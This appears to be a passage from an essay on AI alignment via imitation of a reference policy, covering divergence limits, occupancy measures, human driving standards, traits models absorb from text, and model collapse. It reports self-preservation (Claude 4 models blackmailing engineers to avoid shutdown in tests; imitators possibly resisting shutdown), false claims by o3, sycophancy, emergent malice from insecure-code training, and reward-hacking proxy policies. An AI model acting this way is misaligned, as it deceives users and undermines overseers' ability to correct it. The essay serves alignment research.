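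Suppose the email assistant's proxy measures how soon messages leave the inbox, and the user's policy is entirely acceptable. As before, she leaves the supplier's message in place 19% of the time and never empties the mailbox. Emptying the mailbox scores best because it clears every message at once. With a total variation limit of 0.09, the highest-scoring policy moves 9 percentage points of probability from leaving the message in place to emptying the mailbox. After fifty such messages, the chance that the assistant has not emptied the mailbox is under 1%.

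Developers add a limit because they distrust the behavior that maximizes the proxy. A total variation limit still allows that behavior, only less often. Cohen and colleagues conclude that KL is the better regularizer, because the assistant would never empty the mailbox under any finite KL budget.

### The robot that copies only failures

The bounds so far assume that the AI can get close to the reference, but Christiano's block-stacking robot, an example from Arbital, can't. A person stacks some blocks in about 3 seconds 95% of the time, and the pile collapses the other 5%. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in the same way a person does.

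Let the robot fail with probability $f$ and succeed slowly otherwise. The person never succeeds slowly, so any $f$ below 1 makes the KL divergence from the robot to the person infinite. If the robot fails every time, the divergence is

$$1\cdot\ln\frac{1}{0.05}=\ln 20\approx 3.0\ \text{nats}.$$

The closest mimic therefore knocks the pile over every time. Chi-squared and a likelihood-ratio cap lead to the same choice, with values of 19 and 20. KL in the other direction is infinite whatever the robot does, because the robot can never succeed fast. Total variation is 0.95 both for a useless robot that always fails and for a good one that fails 5% of the time and otherwise succeeds slowly.

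The problem remains even when no divergence is infinite. Suppose the person stacks slowly once in a thousand trials and fails fifty times as often. The KL-closest robot then fails 98% of the time, because it copies the ratio between the two things it can do. In general, an imitator that can reproduce only part of a person's behavior gets closest by copying that part in its original proportions, so one that can reproduce only her mistakes will make only mistakes. Similarly, if a user settles most things by phone and ignores the rest, an email assistant that can't make phone calls will ignore everything.

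We want the robot to succeed slowly, which the human never does. For that reason, Christiano didn't want the copycat's guarantee. He thought the sensible response was to go back to maximizing something, such as a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended behavior, though that brings back some of the dangers of maximization. Another option is to measure closeness using a coarser description of what happened. If we record only whether the blocks ended up stacked, the robot can match the person perfectly. But then someone has to decide that speed doesn't matter, which is a small part of the value judgment that the reference was supposed to replace.

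### Budgets per step and budgets per task

A limit of 10 nats is hard to interpret without knowing whether it covers one action or a whole day. With KL divergence, it is simple to convert limits on single steps into a limit on the whole sequence. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which describes a method for keeping a language model from reproducing copyrighted text, uses the *chain rule*, under which the divergence over a whole response equals the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the model's own responses. If the divergence at each token stays within a set limit, whatever came before it, and those limits add up to $K$, the divergence over the whole response stays within $K$.

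The reverse isn't true. An assistant with a limit of 10 nats for a day of fifty messages can copy its user exactly for forty-nine of them and use all 10 nats on the last, where it may do something the user would do one time in a million with a probability of 76%. A limit of 0.2 nats per message holds the chance at any one message to 2.2%. But if every message offers the same opportunity, the chance that it happens at least once that day can still reach 67%.

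Small budgets per token are easy to misread for the same reason. Cohen and colleagues trained a model to play a teacher and rewarded it for positive-sounding replies from a simulated student. They allowed it 10 or 20 nats of KL divergence in a 256-token conversation, or roughly 0.04 or 0.08 nats per token. The model used much of the budget early on to switch to empty messages, and continuing to send them then added very little divergence. When the researchers doubled the conversation's length and kept the total budget fixed, the share of empty messages stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, although the average divergence per token had halved. They advise developers to measure total KL instead of KL per token.

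Caps on the likelihood ratio become restrictive over long tasks. If a cap of $e^{10}$ is spread evenly over fifty messages, the assistant can be at most 1.22 times as likely as its user to take any action in each message. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives an example of what happens without a cap on the whole task. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, one of which earns a reward, and the reference picks each half the time. At a moderate penalty, the agent picks the rewarded action 73% of the time, a ratio of 1.46. After fifty rewarded choices in a row, the ratio is about 180 million, and it has no upper limit if the task can go on indefinitely. The KL divergence over the same fifty steps is only about 5.5 nats.

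One practical compromise lets the cap grow with the response's length. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) describes a way to keep a general model on topic by comparing it with a small "guide" model trained only on text about that topic. The general model proposes a response, and the system accepts it only if the log-ratio of the general model's probability for it to the guide's, divided by the response's length, is below a threshold. The permitted ratio grows exponentially with length, but the test can still give useful protection because the guide's probability for an off-topic response falls quickly as the response gets longer.

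### Close actions, distant situations

A policy's actions can stay close to the reference policy's at every step and still lead to very different states. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows this with a simulated diabetes patient. The proxy reward prioritizes saving money on insulin, so the trained policy gives slightly less than the reference does. Each dose looks normal, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

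They recommend comparing *occupancy measures* instead. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of its time that it spends in each situation $s$ taking each action $a$, with later steps discounted by a factor $\gamma$:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\Big]$$

Laidlaw and colleagues proved that penalizing the average divergence between action distributions can't guarantee an improvement over the reference, for almost any choice of divergence or penalty. Their counterexample has a good state and a bad state that a policy can never leave. Suppose the discount factor is $\gamma=0.99$, and the reference moves from the good state to the bad one with probability 1% per step, while the trained policy does so with probability 2%. The divergence at each step in the good state is only 0.004 nats, but the trained policy spends about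 a third more discounted time in the bad state than the reference does.

By the chain rule, the probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The environment's probabilities cancel when we divide one policy's path probability by the other's. A cap on the total divergence therefore limits which situations the AI reaches, but a cap on the average divergence per step doesn't, because many small differences can accumulate in the same direction.

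For occupancy measures, Laidlaw and colleagues proved a positive result. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have correlation $c$ over the reference's behavior, and measure gains over the reference in standard deviations. Then

$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ \frac1c\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_\rho)}\right).$$

For instance, if the correlation is 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 1, a proxy gain above 0.6 guarantees a true gain. In some environments no policy can make the right-hand side positive, but maximizing it at least keeps the AI from doing worse than the reference.

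In the glucose simulation, the reference policy scored −72.6 on true reward (in thousands, higher is better), and training on the proxy with no penalty gave −599. The best KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, slightly worse than not training at all. Penalizing occupancy gave −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with chi-squared, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. Penalizing occupancy instead of actions mattered much more here than the choice of divergence.

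For a chatbot that answers one prompt, the two approaches are the same, because its answers don't affect which prompt comes next. Laidlaw and colleagues expected them to differ once developers trained language models over many turns or with tools. This applies to an assistant that handles a day's mail.

Occupancy is harder to measure, however, because it has no simple formula. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network to distinguish one policy's situations and actions from the other's, then estimated the divergence from the network's outputs. The choice of divergence also still matters. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can do something extreme a small fraction of the time while adding very little to the KL divergence, and comparing occupancy measures doesn't fix that. Suppose an assistant is certain to leak the salary file once in a task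 of 1,000 steps, and its user does so in one task in a million. Without discounting, the leak takes up a thousandth of the assistant's time. The KL divergence between the occupancy measures can then be as low as 0.013 nats, while the chi-squared divergence is about 1,000.

### The measures compared

In this table, $p$ is the probability that the reference does something terrible.

| Measure | Guarantee | Failure |
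|---|---|---|
| Total variation at most $\delta$ | The AI does it with probability at most $p+\delta$ | Rare disasters can become vastly more likely, and a proxy maximizer puts all its added probability on the actions that score best |
| KL, reference to AI, at most $K$ | At most about $1-e^{-K}$ for small $p$ | Allows actions the reference never takes |
| KL, AI to reference, at most $K$ | At most about $(K+\ln 2)/\ln(1/p)$, and zero if $p=0$ | The bound falls very slowly as $p$ falls, and the AI can save the budget for one moment |
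| Chi-squared at most $X$ | At most $p+\sqrt{pX}$, and zero if $p=0$ | The permitted increase, as a multiple of $p$, grows as events get rarer |
| Likelihood ratio at most $M$ | At most $Mp$, and zero if $p=0$ | Ratios multiply over steps, so a cap on a long task leaves little freedom at each one |
| Chi-squared between occupancy measures | A minimum true gain, if the proxy correlates with the true reward | Needs a trained network to estimate it, and the minimum may never be above zero |

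## Choosing whose behavior to copy, and checking its flaws

Most of these limits depend on $p$, the probability that the reference does something terrible. If the user leaks the salary file one day in thirty, a likelihood-ratio cap of 2 lets the assistant leak it up to one day in fifteen. Somebody therefore has to choose a reference and find out what it does wrong, because measuring how closely the assistant matches it can't do either.

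### Who could serve as the reference

For the email assistant, the obvious person to copy is the user. Her old mail shows how she did this job, and her colleagues can say whether she is careful. But one person's record has gaps. If she has never received a forged invoice, her mail doesn't show how she would treat one.

A company could instead hire a few experienced assistants, vet them, and send them test mail that includes forged invoices. *Just Imitate Humans?* describes such people in the house with the computer as "happy humans who earnestly try to follow instructions." Vetted demonstrators probably give the best examples, but each example costs more, and the vetting reflects the vetters' own ideas of good work.

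Records from a large crowd cover more situations for the money. An imitator of pooled records learns a mixture of everyone's behavior rather than the majority's, so bad behavior doesn't average out. If one clerk in a hundred steals whenever she can, a perfect imitator of the pool steals at 1% of first opportunities. Once it has stolen, the best prediction is that it will steal again, because only the thief's records contain thefts. Pooling does limit the worst case, because a company that instead copies one clerk chosen at random has a 1% chance of copying the thief's behavior into every assistant it sells.

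The broadest group to copy is everyone who has written on the web, as captured by a base model. The model covers nearly everything people write about, and developers can compute its probabilities exactly, which they can't do for any person. But it can reproduce many ways of behaving, so it isn't a single policy in the ordinary sense. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who can write a huge cast of characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional machines. An AI that stays close to the base model stays close to that whole cast, and the prompt largely determines which character it plays.

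Fine-tuning narrows the range of characters a model plays. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes the later training stages as teaching the model to play one character, a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, that research found a direction in the model's internal activity that tracks how assistant-like its current character is, with helpful human professionals close to the assistant end. Emotional conversations could make the model drift away from that end. A fine-tuned reference is therefore easier to vouch for than a base model, but mostly in the kinds of conversation its developers tested.

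An earlier deployed model has a track record that can cover far more days of mail than any laboratory test, but that record is only evidence about similar work. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted overwhelmingly of ordinary chat. That training had been enough when people mostly chatted with the models, but not when the models used tools on their own. In fictional test scenarios, some of them blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown.

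### Trusting a reference for one thing

No candidate on this list deserves complete trust, but some uses don't require it. For their theorems, Cohen and colleagues require only that a trusted policy avoid the "particular bad outcomes" that concern the designers. The bound $r\le Mp$ for leaking the salary file likewise depends only on how often the reference leaks it, so a clerk who is rude, slow and bad with time zones can still be an excellent reference for limiting leaks.

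This makes the choice much easier. A company can list the outcomes it fears and estimate the clerk's rate for each, rather than judge whether the clerk is a good person. However, the audit covers only the listed outcomes. The cap still applies to the others, but it multiplies a rate that nobody has checked.

Trusting a reference in only some respects isn't enough when the assistant's target is to match it, because the assistant then copies the reference's rudeness and mistakes with time zones along with its discretion.

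### A legal standard built on an imaginary driver

Great Britain has written a human reference into law for self-driving cars. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to draw up safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers." "Careful and competent" was already the legal benchmark for human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

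The careful and competent driver is an ideal rather than a person or a population, because nobody drives that way all the time. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, explains that this ideal sets a higher standard than the average driver would, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. The Law Commissions, which recommend legal reforms, had also considered two alternatives, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault and a system that is safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but opinions differed beyond that.

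It's hard to measure a car against a hypothetical driver. The department didn't include a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, though some people asked for one. It expects British fleets to be too small for statistically significant results in the short to medium term, it doesn't fully trust local collision records, and crash figures arrive only after the government has had to decide.

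The shortage of data is severe. If careful drivers cause one death per 200 million miles, then by the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. The department cites research by Waymo, an American self-driving company, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. This is strong evidence about a more common kind of crash, but the department notes that the comparison is with average drivers.

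The draft relies instead on ten principles of observable behavior, including obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and behaving predictably. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has helped adapt its examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering something similar, and defines a careful and competent driver as one who drives well enough to enter the training program for examiners. Both methods use the judgment of real experts in place of an imaginary driver.

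Engineers have also written software models of the imaginary driver. Since 2021, UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, has used models of human drivers to set benchmarks in three types of scenario. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) warns that a model of a less skilled driver could let an unsatisfactory vehicle pass.

Waymo has its own reference driver model, called NIEON, which represents a driver who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the model's response times come from a statistical fit to people who were watching the road when trouble started. Waymo chooses how good the reference driver is, and can make the test stricter or more lenient by changing the response time. It uses different settings for conflicts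 with vehicles and with vulnerable road users such as pedestrians.

These tests also check only part of what a careful driver does. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, object that simulated tests concentrate on avoiding collisions and neglect the rest of good driving. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) questions the simplified scenarios in Regulation 157, and compares the driver models' performance in them with their performance in the recorded traffic that the scenarios represent.

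The law usefully sets only a minimum standard, whereas indistinguishability requires a match. A car that brakes sooner than any person could would therefore pass, though a distinguisher would identify it immediately. But to apply the minimum, the department had to write down what good driving consists of, which the human reference was supposed to make unnecessary. Driving at least has a rulebook and professional examiners to draw on, while most office work has neither.

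Other countries are adopting the same reference. On June 24, 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It requires them to drive at least as well as a competent human. Its supporters include China, the European Union, Japan and the United States (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). In Britain, according to the law firm CMS, the consultation ran until September 9. The government can't authorize any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament approve the final principles.

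### Flaws that models take from people

The draft British principles require that human driving data used for comparison come from drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Web text comes from people who passed no such test, and their flaws can reach a model trained on it because information about who is speaking helps predict what comes next. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a *persona* as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. On the view it describes, a base model learns many personas, and later training assembles the assistant from pieces of them. The assistant can then end up with values its developers never intended.

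*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested whether an assistant picks up misconduct from stories that contain only human characters. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 only to write stories, using 6,000 short examples in which one person helps another with an everyday problem. In some, the person asking for help turns rude, and the helper starts giving subtly harmful advice while still sounding friendly. They then tested the model as an ordinary assistant in 720 conversations with a polite user and 720 with a user who insulted it halfway through. None of the test situations had appeared in the stories.

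When 100 of the 6,000 stories were sabotage stories, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. Without any sabotage stories, the rate with a rude user was 0.9%. In one conversation, the assistant gave sensible advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, but after an insult it recommended bypassing the breaker.

An AI model wrote these stories for the experiment, so the 16% figure doesn't measure how much spite assistants have absorbed from real human writing. The experiment does show that a model can absorb spite from its training text, and that spot checks could easily miss it. For example, an email assistant trained on a user who retaliates against rude suppliers would look fine in every test with a polite supplier.

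A trait can spread to a model even when no character in the training stories acts on it, so checking only what demonstrators say and do can miss it. In another experiment, the helpers always gave good advice about spreadsheets, but the narration hinted through their body language that they disliked the work. Two AI judges removed every story that stated the preference outright. After training on the remaining stories, the assistant became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks.

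#### Some people count for more

The same research found a bias in whose traits the assistant adopts. The researchers had helpful characters start talking about bees, and dismissive characters about crows, when someone said not to do something. After training on both, the assistant mostly talked about bees. When the researchers told the model to act unhelpful and dismissive, it adopted more traits from the dismissive characters. They call this the *affinity effect*, meaning that the model's current character adopts more from people who resemble it.

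A subtly dishonest professional in the training data may do more damage to an assistant than an obvious villain would, which is a reason to vet even the demonstrators who seem most trustworthy.

The affinity effect also favored characters linked to elite universities such as Yale and Cambridge over those linked to places such as the University of Northern Iowa. Although the university played no part in the stories, the assistant took more habits from the elite group in one experiment and more moral beliefs in another. The researchers infer that the model represents its assistant as similar to people from elite universities. A developer who collects demonstrations from a representative crowd could therefore still get an assistant that leans toward one small part of it. These results aren't evidence that the assistant treats users from other places worse.

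#### Falsehood and flattery

Training a model to copy a speaker's style can also give it the speaker's false beliefs. Marks and colleagues describe a model that other researchers trained to use archaic names for birds. Its outputs also included the claim that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the late 19th century. Someone who uses those names was probably writing then, so the training also made the model more likely to express that writer's other beliefs.

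Other falsehoods come from copying people accurately, so better imitation would not prevent them. OpenAI's o3 sometimes said that it had run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. A person could have written either message truthfully. Similarly, an email assistant could promise to bring the contract on Thursday because its user always does. These individual cases don't show how often such falsehoods occur.

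Sycophancy is a tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Marks and colleagues recount that interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, found a pattern of activity that is strong when the model reads text in which people are being sycophantic. When they switched this pattern on artificially, the assistant became sycophantic too. This suggests that models reuse what they learned from sycophantic people, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from human text and how much from later training on people's ratings. *Story Imprinting* reports that Kimi-K2.6 sometimes withdrew safe advice after an insult, even without any training on the paper's stories. The paper concludes from the transcripts that the model was treating the insult as a rejection of the advice and giving way.

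There is similar evidence for malicious conduct. Researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code without telling the user, and the models began to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues explain this as the models taking on the character of someone who would write such code. In GPT-4o, the internal feature that most strongly controlled the change was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening the feature made the model's conduct worse, and weakening it made the conduct better. The training seems to have brought out a kind of character the model had already learned from text.

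### Text about AI

Human writing also contains many stories about machines that turn on their makers. An assistant is usually told that it is an AI, and a base model given the same prompt predicts what an AI would do. Much of its training data about AI behavior is science fiction, so the reference may behave more like a hostile fictional AI, such as HAL 9000, than like any human.

For example, Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a half-sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips." Making paperclips is the standard example of a misguided machine goal in writing about AI risk, and nothing in Anthropic's training plausibly rewards it.

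In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, along with material about sinister nonhuman minds. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AIs in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

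The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of which served an AI's own power or survival at its developers' expense. They drew some scenarios from articles and also used these to generate the synthetic documents. The other scenarios came from textbooks, and no synthetic documents covered them.

| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
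|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents on AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents on AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that bad examples corrupt a model, because guessing would give 50% and the textbook scenarios show no change. The effect of good examples is much more convincing because it is large and carried over to scenarios that the added documents didn't cover.

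The good examples still helped after the later training stages. When prompted to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained with added bad examples also ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that plentiful examples of bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target.

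Anthropic reached a similar view about the blackmail. Euronews (2026) quotes the company as saying it believes the behavior originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil. Kutasov and colleagues think the model fell back on what AIs do in stories because the test scenario resembled the opening of a dramatic story and the safety training hadn't covered anything like it. In one test, the model misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

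They then trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow) and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In their experiments, the gains from such training survived later reinforcement learning. This shows that better stories help, but it doesn't prove that bad ones caused the problem. The filtered model in *Alignment Pretraining* is more direct evidence about the cause, though it is far smaller than Claude and only answered two-choice questions.

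### People in extreme situations

Removing the fictional robots and hiring decent people may not be enough to make imitation safe. In the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?*, Wei Dai, who has written about AI safety for many years, shared another commenter's concern that humans, and therefore imitations of them, might not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. He calls these *human safety problems*. A decent person can be kind and sensible for forty years because nothing very strange happened in that time, and their record won't show what they would do under conditions that no person has faced.

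An AI can meet such conditions in its first week. It may run as thousands of copies, or learn that its operators plan to replace it. People are poor models for the second case in particular. As Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, remarked in a 2025 talk on human-likeness in AI alignment, humans don't let you shut them down, and they don't much like brainwashing either. A faithful imitation of a decent person might therefore resist being switched off or retrained, and the better the imitation, the worse this gets. (Total power is another such condition, and the argument over it came up earlier.)

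Marks and colleagues suggest that developers write examples of traits that few characters have, such as being comfortable with shutdown or with having no lasting memory. That is sensible, but it implies that developers have no human to copy in these situations.

*Just Imitate Humans?* received a partial defense from its author in the same discussion. An imitator only has to predict people in the situations it will meet, and its operators can keep those situations fairly ordinary by offering good incentives for tasks that people can do. If everyone is reasonably content, an imitator would have to be very unlike a human to organize a rebellion. This seems right for a controlled office, but it is less persuasive for an assistant that reads mail from strangers, since any of them can send it something its demonstrators never saw.

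### What filtering leaves out

The usual way to address all of these flaws is to keep the good demonstrations and discard the rest. If a filter keeps a fraction $k$ of the recorded days and removes every day with a fault it can detect, those faults disappear from the reference. Each remaining day then makes up $1/k$ times as large a share of the reference as before, so a fault the filter can't detect becomes at most $1/k$ times as common.

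For the user who deletes 1% of supplier messages, the probability that a day of fifty messages has no deletions is $0.99^{50}\approx 0.61$. Throwing out every day with a deletion is often acceptable, even though it removes about 39% of the data and can make the faults that the filter misses up to 1.65 times as common.

The damage to coverage is more serious, because people behave worst in difficult situations. Suppose the record has 1,000 days, 10 of which involved a crisis, such as a server failure or a fraud attempt. The user behaves acceptably on 90% of ordinary days and 5% of crisis days. On average, the filter keeps 891 ordinary days and half a crisis day, and there is a 60% chance that it keeps no crisis days. The new reference has an excellent record, but an imitator trained on it learns little or nothing about how to act in a crisis.

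A model trained without the user's bad crisis days will still act in some way during a crisis. Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training has gaps, a model tends to revert to what it learned from general text. If so, removing those days would leave the model to draw on the behavior of all the characters in web text, including the villains, and the user's worst behavior might have been a better reference.

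Developers can also keep the bad examples but label them, which researchers call *conditioning*. Marks and colleagues describe a version called inoculation prompting. If the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly malicious, because writing it is now just following instructions. A developer could similarly mark the days when the user lost her temper, then ask the imitator to behave as she did on the other days. This keeps the crises in the record, but it can only select among things that people did, so if nobody handled a certain crisis well, there is no good behavior to select.

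Experiments suggest that selecting good examples achieves fairly little by itself. Kutasov and colleagues generated scenarios much like their tests, in which the AI could reach its goal by doing something unethical. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it didn't and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on those, but the misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when they prompted the model to discuss its ethical reasons, filtered the results again, and removed the prompt before training. In the first set of transcripts, the AI had often just ignored the temptation, which apparently doesn't teach a model much about resisting it.

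They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each of its draft answers to fit its constitution more closely. The misalignment rate was 19% without this rewriting and about 1% with it.

The same pattern appears in the experiments by Tice and colleagues. Their filter flagged 9.3% of the main training text, and filtering helped much less than adding good examples. Doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. The filter had removed most of the text about AIs, whether they behaved well or badly, so the model had little to learn from about how AIs behave.

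Developers therefore increasingly fill the gaps with newly written demonstrations. In both of these projects, AI models wrote nearly all of them, so the better-behaved reference was no longer really a record of human behavior.

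## Keeping AI-generated text out of the human record

Suppose the email assistant handles half of its user's supplier mail for a year. The user deletes 1% of her half, and the assistant, which imitates her imperfectly, deletes 5% of its half. The company then trains the next version on the whole mailbox, where the deletion rate is 3%. If the next version copies this record perfectly, it will delete three times as often as the user does. If the assistant had handled all the mail, the new record would contain none of the user's own decisions.

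*Contamination* is the presence of AI-generated text in data that people take to be human-written. The web is becoming contaminated, so a base model trained on recent pages learns from earlier models as well as from people. A developer who uses that base model as a human reference is therefore judging new models partly by how earlier ones behaved.

### How much of the record is AI-written

The best estimate for the web comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com addresses and about 6% on .edu and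 .gov addresses.

AI detectors make many mistakes, so the researchers measured the error rates and corrected for them. Pages archived before 2022 contain almost no AI text, so nearly every flag on them is a false alarm. The main detector flagged 4.5% of the old English-only pages and 28.5% of the old bilingual ones. It caught about 73% of the AI-written benchmark text in English but only 36% in other languages. The researchers also checked the English pages with a second detector that works on a different principle.

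*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used the same main detector as Visokay and colleagues but flagged only 10% of English pages in July 2026. It didn't correct for missed AI text. If the detector misses 27% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text, a raw 10% corresponds to a true share of about 13%, so misses explain only a small part of the gap between the two studies. The teams also set their thresholds differently, and Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters. The exact share is therefore uncertain, though both studies found a steep rise. Pew flagged 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of all pages carry a date.

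Scientific papers have higher rates. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimate that 89% of open-access biomedical papers from December 2025 had some AI help with the writing, as did 68% of abstracts. Their method doesn't classify individual papers. It uses 379 words that became suddenly more common after ChatGPT, and compares how often each one appears with the trend from 2018 to 2022. For example, that trend predicts the word "these" in 33% of abstracts, but it appeared in 50%. Even if every AI-assisted abstract contained "these", the AI-assisted share $\beta$ would have to satisfy

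$$0.33(1-\beta)+\beta=0.50,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\beta\approx0.25.$$

That is a lower bound, because some AI-assisted abstracts don't use the word. Adding more words to the search raises the bound, until nearly every AI-assisted abstract contains at least one of them. In simulations where the true share was known, the estimate came within 2 percentage points of it.

The 89% figure counts a paper if AI helped with any part of it, so it doesn't mean that AI wrote 89% of the text. In random 255-word passages, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. Earlier counts were lower partly because of their methods. For 2024, Kobak's previous approach and similar ones gave 12% to 16%, while the new one gives 31% for abstracts. Another approach measures the vocabulary of AI text directly, and its results depend heavily on the models and prompts researchers choose. For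 the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024, Liang and colleagues got 18% with it and Geng and Trotta got 35%.

Asking authors whether they use AI is a useful check that needs no detector. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, which Holzwarth and colleagues compare with their own estimates, over 70% of respondents said they used AI for help with writing. Some people may not admit to it, so the true share could be higher.

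People may also be picking up AI's language habits. Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence from Yakura and colleagues (2024) that this is happening in speech, and other evidence that some writers now avoid words associated with AI. They don't know which effect is stronger. Bestvater and colleagues found that the frequency of em dashes on the web had roughly doubled since 2023, and that of the "it's not just X, it's Y" construction had nearly tripled, but these counts can't distinguish AI text from the writing of people who copy AI. *Technohybridism* (2026) describes a social loop in which people keep some of the language they get from AI, which later becomes training data. If this loop is strong, even a perfect detector wouldn't recover the human reference of 2021, because people writing unaided could still pass on a chatbot's habits.

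### How repeated copying narrows a reference

*Model collapse* is the loss of information when each model trains on the output of the one before. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They found that rare events disappear first, and that later models settle into a narrow range of outputs with little resemblance to the original data. Finite samples are enough to cause this, even if every model fits its data perfectly.

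Suppose the user checks a suspicious invoice by phone once in every 1,000 messages. The probability that a sample of 1,000 messages contains no such call is

$$(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx e^{-1}\approx 0.37.$$

A model that copies the frequencies in that sample will never call, and neither will any later model trained only on its output. If the sample does contain a call, the next generation runs the same risk again. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how fast this goes. If a behavior should appear $\lambda$ times in a sample, the probability that it is gone after $k$ generations is about

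$$e^{-\lambda g_k},\qquad g_1=1,\quad g_{k+1}=1-e^{-g_k}.$$

For the phone call, $\lambda=1$, and the probability of loss is 53% after two generations and 84% after ten. Common behaviors last far longer. One that appears 100 times in a very large sample has an even chance of surviving about 290 generations. (A real language model would give the call a tiny probability instead of zero, but the user would hardly notice the difference.)

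The variety of ordinary behavior shrinks too. Let the user's replies average 60 words with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 20. Fit a normal distribution to $n$ of them, generate $n$ new lengths from it, fit again, and so on. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the *sample's* mean $\bar x$, which is always a little too small because the sample's mean sits in the middle of that particular sample:

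$$\frac1n\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2=\frac1n\sum_i(x_i-\mu)^2-(\bar x-\mu)^2.$$

On average, the first term on the right is $\sigma^2$ and the second is $\sigma^2/n$, so each generation multiplies the expected variance by $1-1/n$. With $n=100$, 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations, a standard deviation of 12 words. After 500 generations less than 1% is left, and nearly every reply has the same length. The mean also drifts, because each sample's mean differs slightly from the last one. The expected squared drift adds up to $\sigma^2$, so the process ends at one fixed length, typically about as far from 60 words as a random reply from the user's mail.

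Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ keeps the variance from shrinking on average. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero, because each generation multiplies it by a random factor. A 20% fall followed by a 20% rise leaves 96% of the original variance, so a typical chain shrinks while a few unusual ones grow and keep the average from falling. With either divisor, collapse takes on the order of $n$ generations, and Suresh and colleagues conclude that it would be very slow with large samples.

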